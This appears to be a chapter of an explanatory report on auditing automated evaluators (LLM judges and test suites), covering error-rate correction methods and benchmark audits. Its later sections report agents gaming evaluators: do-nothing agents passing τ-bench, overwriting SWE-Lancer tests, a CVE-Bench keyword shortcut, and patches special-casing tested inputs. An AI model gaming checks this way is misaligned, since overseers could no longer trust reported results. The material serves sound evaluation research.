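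People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading is how they find out what their criteria are. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Written criteria can also hide disagreement. Two participants wanted no hashtags in the lists, and the tool gave both the same check for the "#" character. One was happy for "#Nike" to appear as "Nike", but the other wanted the name left out altogether, so the check didn't match the second participant's grades.

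Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled if participants had had more time, because participants changed them in response to the model's outputs, and a new model would produce different outputs. They compare this to courts, which keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. The study was small and used one task, so it shows that criteria drift happens but not how common it is.

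Drift in human grading can make an evaluator look worse than it is. If the human labels from Monday follow a strict rule and those from Friday a looser one, no evaluator can match both, and some of its apparent errors will come from the graders' change of standard. Graders can address this by grading a first batch, settling the criteria, and then regrading that batch. One of the neuroradiologists in *BrainTRACE* did this after the researchers finalized the marking scheme.

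The remedy has its own risks. The two participants who relaxed the rule on proper nouns may have realized what they wanted, or just got used to the model's mistakes. People who revise their criteria after seeing the evaluator's verdicts may also move towards those verdicts without noticing. It is safer to hide the verdicts until the criteria are final, and then measure agreement on new items.

### A judge that passed its audit

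Some AI judges do well when people check their verdicts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, 2026) built Brain Researcher, a system that helps AI agents analyse brain scans. They used AI judges to score it, mostly on whether the sources it cited supported its claims. They then checked a random 20% of the scored results (272 items) by hand and confirmed 261 of the verdicts (96%), with a kappa of 0.94.

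All 11 disagreements were small and concerned citations. In nine, the judge called a source unrelated when it arguably gave partial support. In one, it was too generous, and in the last, it called a source unrelated when the source contradicted the claim. Chen and colleagues report that the share of supported citations rose from 4.6% to 22.0%, and they conclude that this understates the improvement because the judges were strict.

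That conclusion is too favourable. Correcting the nine strict verdicts wouldn't raise the 22.0%, because partial support didn't count towards it, and correcting the generous one could lower it slightly. Still, there are too few disagreements for lenient judging to explain the improvement.

Random sampling and a published list of every disagreement make this a better audit than most. But the people who checked the verdicts had built the system, and they worked from the judges' recorded verdicts, which makes it easy to accept a plausible one. Of the 272 items, 245 came from a single benchmark, so the kappa is weak evidence about agreement on the other tasks.

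In another part of the same project, a human reviewer found an error by reading the code and the results, not just the verdicts. An AI agent was testing whether one kind of brain connection differed more between patients and healthy people than another kind did. It counted every statistically significant result as support, including those that pointed the opposite way, and the system's automated review missed this. Correcting the error reduced the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis from nearly all to half.

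### Does every check need another check?

People who check an evaluator also make mistakes. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged, and the examiners whose marks OpRaise used often agree only moderately. Someone should presumably check these people too, but that person will also make mistakes, so an audit can never finish if every verdict must be verified before it counts.

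Omar and colleagues point out that many tasks have no separate truth to compare labels with, so human judgement defines the right label. If customers read a reply carefully and find it rude, no further check can show that it was polite. A tired customer may misread it, so the considered judgement of customers in general is a better standard than any one label. But an audit can't establish whose judgement should count. Omar and colleagues warn that an automated judge can pass their test while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, such as older customers.

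Agreement between people isn't enough to establish a matter of fact. If three teachers overlook the same fault in a program, the program still doesn't work. A fourth teacher may overlook it too, but running the program on the right input will reveal the fault. In such cases, the final check is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

Where such evidence is missing, human labels limit what an audit can establish. If people wrongly label 10% of items as good or poor, a perfect evaluator would disagree with them on those items and seem to have a 10% error rate. Auditors can recheck the disagreements to find out which label was right, but they won't find the mistakes that the people and the evaluator share.

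An imperfect human check is most valuable when its mistakes are independent of the evaluator's. Suppose an evaluator misses 100 of 1,000 faulty pieces of work, and a person who checks everything also misses 10% of them. If the person works independently, about 10 faulty pieces get past both. If the person sees the evaluator's verdict and accepts it without checking half the time, about 55 do.

Dietz and colleagues used human labels to show that an automated judge can overrate search systems that use its own ratings. They took systems from a 2024 TREC task and reordered their results using Umbrela, a judge that rates how relevant a document is. The reordering generally improved the results, according to human labels. But when Umbrela also scored the reordered results, 12 systems got above 0.95 out of 1, while their scores from human labels were 0.68 to 0.72. After the reordering, Umbrela and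 the human labels disagreed about which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice as often as before.

As Shankar and colleagues note, validating an evaluator completely would require grading every output by hand, which would make the evaluator unnecessary. Auditors can sensibly stop when more checking is unlikely to change their decision. The judge in *BrainTRACE* missed 11 of the 26 errors that two neuroradiologists agreed on, and a third opinion is unlikely to make it acceptable. A second check by outsiders could matter more for the judges that scored Brain Researcher. Chen and colleagues found only 11 disagreements in 272 items, so if they had wrongly confirmed 11 other verdicts, the judges' true error rate would be twice what the audit found.

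## Estimating an evaluator's error rates and correcting for them

If people know how often an evaluator passes poor work and how often it rejects good work, they can use its pass rate to estimate the true share of good work in a pool. This corrects only the overall figure and doesn't show which of the accepted pieces are poor.

### Working back from the pass rate

The pass rate p depends on the base rate θ, the sensitivity q1 and the specificity q0:

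p = θ·q1 + (1−θ)(1−q0)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

p = θ(q0 + q1 − 1) + (1 − q0)

The first bracket is Youden's J. Subtracting 1 − q0 from both sides and dividing by J leaves the base rate:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The evaluator from the first section, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, passed 69% of a pool. The formula gives 0.39/0.65, or 60%, which is the true base rate. The same evaluator passed 43% of the weaker pool, and the formula gives 0.13/0.65, or 20%, which is also the true base rate.

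The formula can also give impossible answers, such as a corrected rate of about −8% if the evaluator had passed only 25% of a pool. An evaluator with a specificity of 0.70 should pass 30% of the work even if all of it is poor, so a pass rate of 25% means either that chance lowered the figure or that the specificity is wrong.

### How much uncertainty remains

A team can only estimate an evaluator's error rates. Suppose its calibration set has 100 good and 100 poor pieces, and the evaluator accepts 95 of the good ones and rejects 70 of the poor ones. The estimated specificity is 0.70, but the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.78.

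*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

[p(1−p)/n + (1−θ)²·q0(1−q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1−q1)/m1] / J²

Here n is the number of verdicts used to compute the pass rate, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of poor and good pieces in the calibration set. The first term comes from chance variation in the pass rate, and the other two come from uncertainty about specificity and sensitivity. Collecting more automated verdicts shrinks only the first term. Dividing by J² magnifies all three, so if J were 0.2 instead of 0.65, the same uncertainty in the inputs would produce about ten times the variance.

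The paper turns this into a 95% interval in four steps:

1. Add one right and one wrong verdict to the good pieces in the calibration set, and do the same for the poor ones. Add about two acceptances and two rejections to the other verdicts. Without this step, an evaluator that got all of ten poor pieces right would seem to have a specificity of exactly 1, with no uncertainty.
2. Recalculate the pass rate, the error rates and the corrected rate.
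3. Shift the corrected rate by a small amount that depends on how uncertain each error rate is.
4. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.

With 1,000 verdicts and the calibration set above, the interval runs from about 52% to 68%. With unlimited verdicts, the margin would still be about 7 points on each side. The team could have got about the same 7-point margin by having people label 200 randomly chosen pieces and taking the average, so the evaluator saved it no labels. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 labels with either method.

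The paper's example is a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 that passes 30% of the work. The paper says an interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 labels, but its formula gives a figure closer to 360. The example needs unusually few labels because the corrected rate is zero, so the fourth step removes the lower half of the interval. If the same judge passed 70% of the work, the team would need about 540 labels.

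A team can reduce these numbers by labelling more of whichever kind of work contributes more uncertainty. The paper suggests starting with about ten good and ten poor pieces, then using the error rates estimated from them to divide up the remaining labels. But people have to label pieces to find out which are poor. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) note in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that getting the right mix may therefore take extra labelling, which such calculations usually leave out.

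### Starting from the human labels

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels only to estimate the error rates. But if the labelled pieces are a random sample of the pool, the share of them that people call good is also an estimate of the base rate. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that estimate.

Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen pieces and call 58% of them good. The evaluator passes 66% of the same pieces, and 69% of a very large number of unlabelled ones. Its pass rate on the labelled pieces is 8 percentage points too high, so the method subtracts 8 points from 69% to get 61%.

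The same sum can start from the human average: 58% plus the 3-point difference between the two pass rates. The evaluator was slightly less likely to accept the labelled pieces than the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a little less good work than the pool. Since the evaluator is imperfect, it makes sense to act on only part of that difference. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies it by a weight, λ:

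θ = human average + λ × (pass rate on unlabelled work − pass rate on labelled work)

The program chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. For this evaluator λ is about 0.73, so the estimate is 60.2%. If the verdicts carried no information, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would be the human average.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for these methods. The table applies these formulas to the same evaluator, with a base rate of 60%, 200 randomly chosen labels and unlimited verdicts.

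| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Average of the human labels | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.9 points |

Without the evaluator, it would take about 380 human labels to match PPI++.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the evaluator is perfect, and that no method in a very broad class can beat PPI++ when verdicts and labels are both yes or no. They compared the methods in simulations of 2,000 items, with 1%, 5% or 10% labelled by people. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from basic prediction-powered inference. When the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

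The difference was also large on real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using two judges and human labels for 10% of the comparisons. PPI++ gave 90% intervals that averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they excluded few possible values.

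But the judges were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and there were only 40 to 50 labels for each pair of models. Those labels alone would give an interval about 25 points wide. PPI++ therefore avoided the damage Rogan–Gladen did, but the judges contributed little or nothing to its estimates.

Another approach is to estimate the base rate and both error rates together, choosing the values that make all the data most likely. In the simulations, this did about as well as PPI++. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops such a method, with a version for judges whose accuracy varies by type of output.

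With Rogan–Gladen, a team can reuse old labels when the base rate changes, as long as the error rates don't. This is an important advantage over prediction-powered inference, which needs new labels for each pool because it corrects the average gap between verdicts and labels, and that gap depends on the base rate. In the pool with 60% good work, the evaluator's pass rate was 9 points too high. Subtracting those 9 points from the weaker pool's 43% pass rate would give 34%, when the true figure is 20%.

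### When a correction spreads an error

An evaluator's error rates often depend on whose work it is judging, so rates estimated on one model's work may be wrong for another's. A company that compares twenty models might still reuse them to avoid labeling work from all twenty.

Suppose the company measured a specificity of 0.70 on an old model's work. A new model makes subtler mistakes, and the evaluator's specificity on its work is only 0.50. Sensitivity is 0.95 for both models, and each gets 60% of its work right. The evaluator passes 77% of the new model's work. Using the old specificity, the company calculates

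(0.77 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.65 = 0.72

The old model's corrected rate is 60%, so the new one seems 12 points better even though the two are equally good. Any other model that makes similarly subtle mistakes would get the same undeserved advantage.

Fiedler derives a formula for this error:

error = [θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1−θ) × (change in specificity)] / J

Each change is the new rate minus the reused one, and J is calculated from the reused rates. Here the error is 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.65, or about 12 points. If the reused J had been 0.2, the same drop in specificity would have added 40 points. Any method that relies on shared error rates has this problem, because an evaluator multiplies true differences by J. Recovering them requires dividing by J, which also magnifies any mistake in the rates. Fiedler shows that PPI++ becomes Rogan–Gladen if one shares its labels between models.

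The same study compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judges read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right option. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimates of this lead, in percentage points.

| | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
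|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| J on Qwen 2.5's answers | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Lead from raw pass rates | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Lead from Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Lead from Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Lead from PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates put Gemma far behind, and the 95% intervals for the gap excluded zero by a wide margin. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The shared correction therefore counted nearly every rejection of Gemma's answers as a real mistake, and estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24% when it was actually 77%.

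Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but gave intervals too wide to be useful, including one from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead, probably because the judges were so weak that the estimate relied on a small labelled sample in which Gemma happened to do especially well.

Fiedler recommends two checks before trusting a corrected comparison. The first is to report J for each model, with an interval, and to be cautious when J is low. The second is to report the difference between the two models' J values, also with an interval. If that interval excludes zero, the correction shouldn't use the same error rates for both models. Both checks gave a clear warning in biology.

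A shared correction can produce a false gap between models even when the checks pass. On maths questions, the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero with both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both gaps excluded zero.

J can also stay the same when the error rates change, because a rise in sensitivity can cancel a fall in specificity. If sensitivity in the earlier example rose from 0.95 to 1 and specificity fell from 0.70 to 0.65, J would still be 0.65, but the corrected rate would be about 8 points too high. Something similar happened with engineering questions. Mistral Large's specificity was 0.64 on Gemma's answers and 0.80 on Qwen's, while its sensitivity was slightly higher on Gemma's. The interval for the difference in J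 included zero, but the shared correction gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points instead of the true 1.2. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore worth comparing separately as well.

The second check also needs labels for both models, so sharing error rates saves much less labeling. Fiedler suggests that a team could check a group of models once and then share error rates in later evaluations of those models.

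### The most that a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, even the best correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed for each new system, however many verdicts the judge gives.

The saving depends on r, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With unlimited verdicts, each label is worth

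1/(1−r²)

labels without a judge. To be worth more than two, r² must be above one half.

A judge that is no more accurate than the system can't reach that level. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. A judge that accepted every answer would be right 900 times. Each wrong answer a judge rejects adds one right verdict, and each right answer it rejects takes one away. So if a judge is right at most 900 times, at least half of its rejections must be mistaken. The best such judge would reject all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. Its r² would be 0.44, so each label would be worth 1.8.

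The proof rests on several assumptions:

- People and the judge both mark each answer as simply right or wrong. A slightly weaker version of the limit holds if the judge gives graded scores.
- The human labels are correct, and they cover a random sample of the same work that the judge scores.
- The aim is to estimate one system's average score without bias.
- The judge's verdicts are right no more often than the system's answers.

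The last assumption fits a new model that is better than any available judge. It may not hold when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, because a judge could then be right far more often than the system. In experiments on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

They also show that a judge can often agree with people and still need correction. A judge that agrees with people on 85% of answers can overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15. Without further information, its raw scores can reliably rank only models that differ by more than 30 points. The leading models often differ by a few points, so ranking them reliably from raw scores would require agreement above 99% for every model.

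Choi and colleagues tested how often using a judge reduces the number of labels needed to estimate a model's accuracy. They had eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, which made 56 pairs of a judge and a model. For each pair, they compared the number of labels needed to calibrate a Rogan–Gladen correction with the number needed to estimate accuracy directly. Using the judge required fewer labels in only six pairs, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that includes images.

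When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, 84% of its verdicts were right. But GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so accepting every answer would have been nearly as accurate. Calibrating that judge would take four times as many labels as checking GPT-5.5's answers directly. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where each label used for calibration was as useful as 1.45 labels used to check answers directly.

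These results are partly due to the choice of correction. With a well-chosen λ, PPI++ has no more variance than the human average, so it would not have quadrupled the labels needed, and it might have reduced the number needed for other pairs. But the comparison left out the extra labelling needed to get the right mix of good and poor answers. Judges also cost money to run, and for one of the six successful pairs, using the judge was cheaper only if a human label cost more than $21.55.

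A team can manage with somewhat fewer labels even without a judge. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, then checked a random sample from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error of the estimate was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for an ordinary random sample. The stated confidence didn't need to be accurate, because they used it only to group the answers.

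### Random audits that continue as work arrives

Dorner and colleagues' limit assumes that people label a simple random sample. But some labels are more useful than others. If a judge's verdict on one kind of work is almost always right, labelling more of that work teaches a team little. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, published a method in November 2026 that spends more of the labels where the answer is uncertain. It works as follows:

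1. When a piece of work arrives, one or more judges assess it. A program uses their verdicts and past human labels to predict how a person would label it, and how uncertain that prediction is.
2. The program gives the piece a probability of being audited. The probability is higher when the prediction is less certain, but never falls below a fixed minimum.
3. A random draw decides whether a person labels the piece.
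4. The program updates its estimate of the average human label and the interval around it.
5. The team stops when the interval is narrow enough.

In a simple form of the estimate, a piece that nobody audits counts as its predicted label, f. If a person audits it and gives it the label Y, it counts as

f + (Y − f)/π

where π is the probability of an audit. Suppose the program predicts 0.8 for a piece that a person would label 0, and the chance of an audit is one in four. Three times in four the piece counts as 0.8, and one time in four it counts as 0.8 − 0.8/0.25, or −2.4. The average over many such draws is 0, which is the right label. The same thing happens with any other prediction, however bad, because the larger correction exactly makes up for the audits that didn't take place.

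The method's validity therefore comes from the random draws, so inaccurate judges make the interval wider but don't make it invalid. In simulations, Gao and colleagues tried judges that were all biased in the same direction, judges whose errors were highly correlated, and judges that all failed on the same 8% of the work. In every case the intervals contained the true average at least as often as they should have. Every piece needs the fixed minimum chance of an audit because an error in a piece with no chance could go undetected indefinitely.

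The interval is also unusual because the team can check it after every piece and stop whenever it likes. An ordinary 95% interval loses its guarantee if a team keeps checking it and stops when it likes the result, since each check is another chance to be misled. Gao and colleagues' program instead runs an imaginary bet against every possible value of the average. If a value is the true one, the bet against it is fair, so the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. The program rules out a value once the stake in the bet against it has grown that much.

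One test of the method estimated how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used as a judge, agreed with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, where the true rate was about 62%. The method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the best competing method that also lets a team stop labeling at any time needed about 1,100. On two sets of news articles and headlines, it needed 15% and 17% fewer labels for the same width.

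Being able to stop at any time requires many more labels. A team that fixes its sample size in advance could get an interval 10 points wide from about 360 randomly chosen human labels, without a judge. The new method therefore best suits work that keeps arriving, where people will look at the results as they come in. It can also produce an ordinary interval at a sample size fixed in advance. In a simulation with about 2,000 labels, that interval was 3.4 points wide, compared with about 4.4 for the human labels alone.

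The method still assumes that the human labels are correct and that the mix of work doesn't change. If a new model starts supplying the work halfway through, the earlier labels describe a different pool of work.

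## Testing an evaluator on cases whose answer is known

Estimating an evaluator's error rates takes hundreds of human labels. A team can find many faults with far less work by building cases whose correct verdict it already knows. Xin tested the answer checkers this way, using rewritten answers that were all correct, so every rejection was a mistake. Such tests don't show how often an evaluator will be wrong in use, because the constructed cases don't occur in the same proportions in real work. But a single wrong verdict can expose a false assumption before anyone relies on the evaluator.

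### Submissions that must pass or fail

The quickest test takes two runs. The team gives the evaluator a reference solution, which it must accept, and an empty submission, which it must reject. For the online shop, these could be the developer's finished discount function and a function that does nothing. An evaluator that rejects the finished function may be unable to pass even perfect work, and one that accepts the empty function gives credit for no work.

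*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten benchmarks for AI agents and found that the evaluator in one of them, τ-bench, failed this test badly. Agents in τ-bench handle customers' requests to an airline and a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the booking and refuse. The evaluator checked whether the database ended up in the right state, which is unchanged when the agent should refuse. An agent that did nothing therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. Its airline score was higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

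The evaluator correctly identified the state of the database, but its scoring relied on the false assumption that only an agent that understood the ticket rules would leave the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing a do-nothing agent's score next to the others, so that readers can see how many points an agent can get by doing nothing.

Other useless submissions expose other assumptions an evaluator makes. Some τ-bench tasks required only that the reply contain a certain piece of text, so an agent that replied with the entire database scored 40% on the airline tasks. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, a judge accepted an empty reply to questions marked as having no answer. In SWE-Lancer, a set of programming tasks, agents could overwrite the test files, so one that replaced the tests with a statement that is always true could score 100%. If an evaluator searches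 a reply for the right answer, other useful tests are a reply that denies the answer ("it is not 63 minutes") and one that lists every possible answer.

The reference solution needs rerunning from time to time. In OSWorld, a benchmark that tests whether agents can use a computer, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had stopped working because websites had changed since the benchmark's release. This lowered one leading agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. Rerunning a solution that used to pass would probably have revealed the problem.

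Judging both extremes correctly is only weak evidence that an evaluator works. A test suite that accepted any non-empty function would still accept a correct solution and reject an empty one.

### Changes that should not matter

A stricter test is to take work the evaluator has already judged, change something irrelevant, and run the evaluator again. If the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, even if nobody knows which. For a judge, the change might be swapping the order of two answers or removing bold type. For an answer checker, it might be writing "1/2" as "0.5".

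For a test suite, the equivalent is a second correct program that works differently. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two fixes for a fault in the Redis database. A script could write a large number in scientific notation, and a command that expected plain digits would then refuse it. One patch changed how the script's numbers were formatted, and the other changed a condition in a separate library that turns numbers into text. The two patches share almost no text. A test that runs a script and checks the stored number would accept both, but a test that checks whether the program called a particular helper function might reject one.

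It is hard to be sure that a change is irrelevant. Zhu and colleagues give an example from BIRD, a benchmark in which agents write database queries. One question asks about the country with the smallest population. A query can find the smallest population and return every country that has it, or it can sort the countries by population and return the first. The results differ only if countries tie for the smallest population. In that case, an evaluator that compares results will reject one of the queries, and whether that is a mistake depends on what the person asking wanted.

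An evaluator that never changes its verdict passes every test of this kind, so a team also needs changes that should alter the verdict.

### Planted errors

The team plants an error by making one thing wrong in good work, then checks that the evaluator now rejects the work or lowers its score. For example, a history teacher could move the date of a battle by a century in a good essay and see whether the evaluator takes off marks. The rest of the essay is the same, so any difference in the mark must come from the date or from random variation, which a few repeat runs would reveal.

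The most useful planted errors are those an evaluator could mistake for correct answers. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites. One kind of attack makes the database pause by running the SLEEP command, and the evaluator searched the database's log for that word. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran. According to Zhu and colleagues, this inflated success rates by about 33 percentage points. A team could have found the fault by submitting one query that contained the word but didn't run the command.

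People may not agree that a planted error is an error. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (Chang and Zhu, 2026) examines a private project that used artificial Japanese care notes to test evaluators. A program planted 69 errors in 47 notes by inventing facts or leaving them out. Human reviewers had considered 31 of these errors, in 22 notes. They confirmed 22, rejected nine, and added 79 concerns of their own. Scoring a judge only against the list of planted errors would penalize it for ignoring the nine rejected errors or raising any of the 79 added concerns, even though it might be right to do so. Most of the notes had a single reviewer, so some of the reviewers' decisions may also be mistaken.

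The planted errors also had a different mix of types from the additional errors that reviewers found. Invented facts made up 68% of the planted errors but 94% of the additional ones. A judge that catches 90% of omissions and 50% of invented facts would catch 63% of the planted errors but only 53% of the additional ones.

The project's software also stored the planted errors under a name meant for a judge's findings. A standard scoring program would have reported that the judge's findings were correct 71% of the time (22 of 31) and covered 22% of all the errors (22 of 101), even though the records contained no findings from a judge. Chang and Zhu recommend keeping four separate records: the planted errors, what the judge flagged without access to that record, what people decided about each item, and what else people found.

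### Mutation testing

Programmers have a systematic way of planting errors, called mutation testing:

1. Start with a correct program that passes the test suite.
2. Make many copies of it, each with one small fault. Each copy is a mutant.
3. Run the suite on every mutant. The suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails.
4. Divide the number of mutants killed by the total number of mutants. The result is the mutation score.

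Suppose the shop has four mutants of its discount function. One takes off £6 instead of £5, one accepts the same code twice, one accepts expired codes, and one lets the total fall below zero. A test suite that only applies a £5 code to a £50 basket kills the first and misses the rest, so its mutation score is 25%. The shop can also use the three survivors to decide which tests to write next.

In *TESTSUITEBENCH*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) used mutation testing to measure how well AI agents write tests. They made an average of 74 mutants of each of 165 open-source applications, each of which broke one requirement in the application's specification. The agents wrote a full test suite from the specification. One specification required a command to accept several file paths, and the mutant ignored the second path. Claude Opus 5's test used two paths and detected the mutant,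 while GPT-5.6 Sol's test used only one and missed it.

Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 55.5%, on mutation score, which is the share of planted faults that the tests catch. GPT-6 Astra scored 50.1%. Yet 96.1% of Claude Opus 5's tests and 94.3% of GPT-6 Astra's were valid, meaning that the reference program passed them. A team that only ran the tests on the reference program would have thought these suites much better than they were.

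The benchmark discards invalid tests before it calculates the score. Otherwise an agent could kill every mutant with one test that always fails. But discarding them makes the suites look better than they would be in practice. If a suite has 600 tests and 3.9% of them are invalid, about 23 tests will fail on a correct program. Someone building new software has no reference program for identifying those tests, so requiring every test to pass would block correct work.

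A mutation score also depends on how the faults were chosen. The mutants in this benchmark were built to fail particular tests in the reference suite, so the suite kills all of them. The benchmark therefore includes no faults that the suite can't detect.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

Mutation testing shows whether a test suite rejects bad programs, but it usually involves only one good program, so a suite could reject every mutant and still reject most other correct solutions. Lu and colleagues' benchmark, SWEPatchTest, measures how well a suite rejects incorrect solutions and accepts correct ones. It has 619 programming tasks and 82,579 patches that coding agents wrote for them. The 27,749 patches that pass the official tests count as correct, and the other 54,830 count as incorrect. For each task, an agent writes its own test suite, which then runs on the original faulty code, the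 reference solution and every patch.

The table gives the results for five of the models that wrote suites. Youden's J is calculated from the two rates before it and is slightly too low, because runs without a usable verdict count against both rates. The last column is the share of tasks on which the suite made no mistakes.

| Model that wrote the tests | Correct patches accepted | Incorrect patches rejected | Youden's J | Tasks with no mistakes |
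|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.2% | 88.6% | 0.39 | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.2% | 83.7% | 0.46 | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 85.9% | 0.53 | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.6% | 80.2% | 0.21 | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 74.1% | 0.51 | 5.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's suites were the best at rejecting incorrect patches. Given 500 correct and 500 incorrect patches, they would let through at most 57 incorrect ones, compared with about 70 for Claude Opus 5. But they would also reject about 250 of the correct ones, compared with about 170 for Claude Opus 5.

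Lu and colleagues rank the models by the last column, which is a very strict standard because a task has 133 patches on average and one wrong verdict is enough to fail it. The differences between the top three models could easily be due to chance. J is a better guide for a team that wants to filter patches and can tolerate some mistakes. But the last column does show that passing the reference check is weak evidence that a suite will judge every patch correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference solution in 59% of tasks, and only about one in six of those suites got every patch right.

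One task concerns Caddy, a web server that wouldn't start if its settings listed several default addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test suite for this task correctly failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference solution. It didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch that they reject. It also required an error when the list was empty, so it rejected a patch that the official tests accept. The issue mentions neither the order nor empty lists. The requirement for empty lists was clearly too strict, but leaving the order unchecked may have been right.

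Measuring both rates also helps in training. Lu and colleagues trained a model to write tests, using each of two equally large sets of examples separately. They chose one set using only the reference check, and the other by how well the example suites separated correct patches from incorrect ones. With the second set, the model's suites accepted 50.3% of correct patches instead of 44.0%, and rejected 64.4% of incorrect ones instead of 59.0%.

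### Writing new tests for each submission

Planted errors are faults that somebody thought of, but an agent's patch can go wrong in ways that nobody predicted. *TestJack*, published in October 2026, describes a system that examines each patch that has passed a benchmark's tests and writes new tests for the faults it suspects. The work is done by AI agents, in these steps:

1. An audit agent sets up three copies of the project: one with the patch, one with the reference solution, and one with neither. Any official test that passes on the third copy says nothing about whether the patch works.
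2. The agent splits the task description into separate requirements and notes which ones the official tests check.
3. It looks through the patch for missing requirements, code that no official test runs, and signs of cheating, such as special treatment for the tested inputs.
4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test based on the requirement. The test must pass on the reference solution and fail on the patch.
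5. A reviewer agent compares each test with the task description and throws out any that check for something the description doesn't ask for. If a patch fails at least one remaining test, the system refutes it, meaning that it no longer counts as a success.

Steps 4 and 5 protect against different mistakes. Running a test on the reference solution would show if the test expected the wrong result, and the reviewer should notice if the test checked an incidental choice in that solution.

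The system audited 4,487 passing attempts by models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It refuted 1,545 of them (34.4%), which lowered the success rate over all 8,862 attempts from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% | 74.4% |
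| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% | 16.5% |

The overall figure mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the refutations. On the other four benchmarks combined, the system refuted 18.6% of passing attempts. The DeepSWE result is surprising because its makers wrote the tasks and tests from scratch, partly to avoid the weak tests that other benchmarks inherit from old patches.

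Some of the refutations are hard to dispute. A SWE-bench Pro task required changing Navidrome, a music server, to store the locations of album artwork in a new database column. The official test only checked that a folder scan found "cover.jpg". GPT-5.6 Sol's patch passed without creating the column. The new test set up a database in the normal way and looked for the column, which was there with the reference solution and missing with the patch. The project already had tests that would have caught this, but the benchmark didn't run them.

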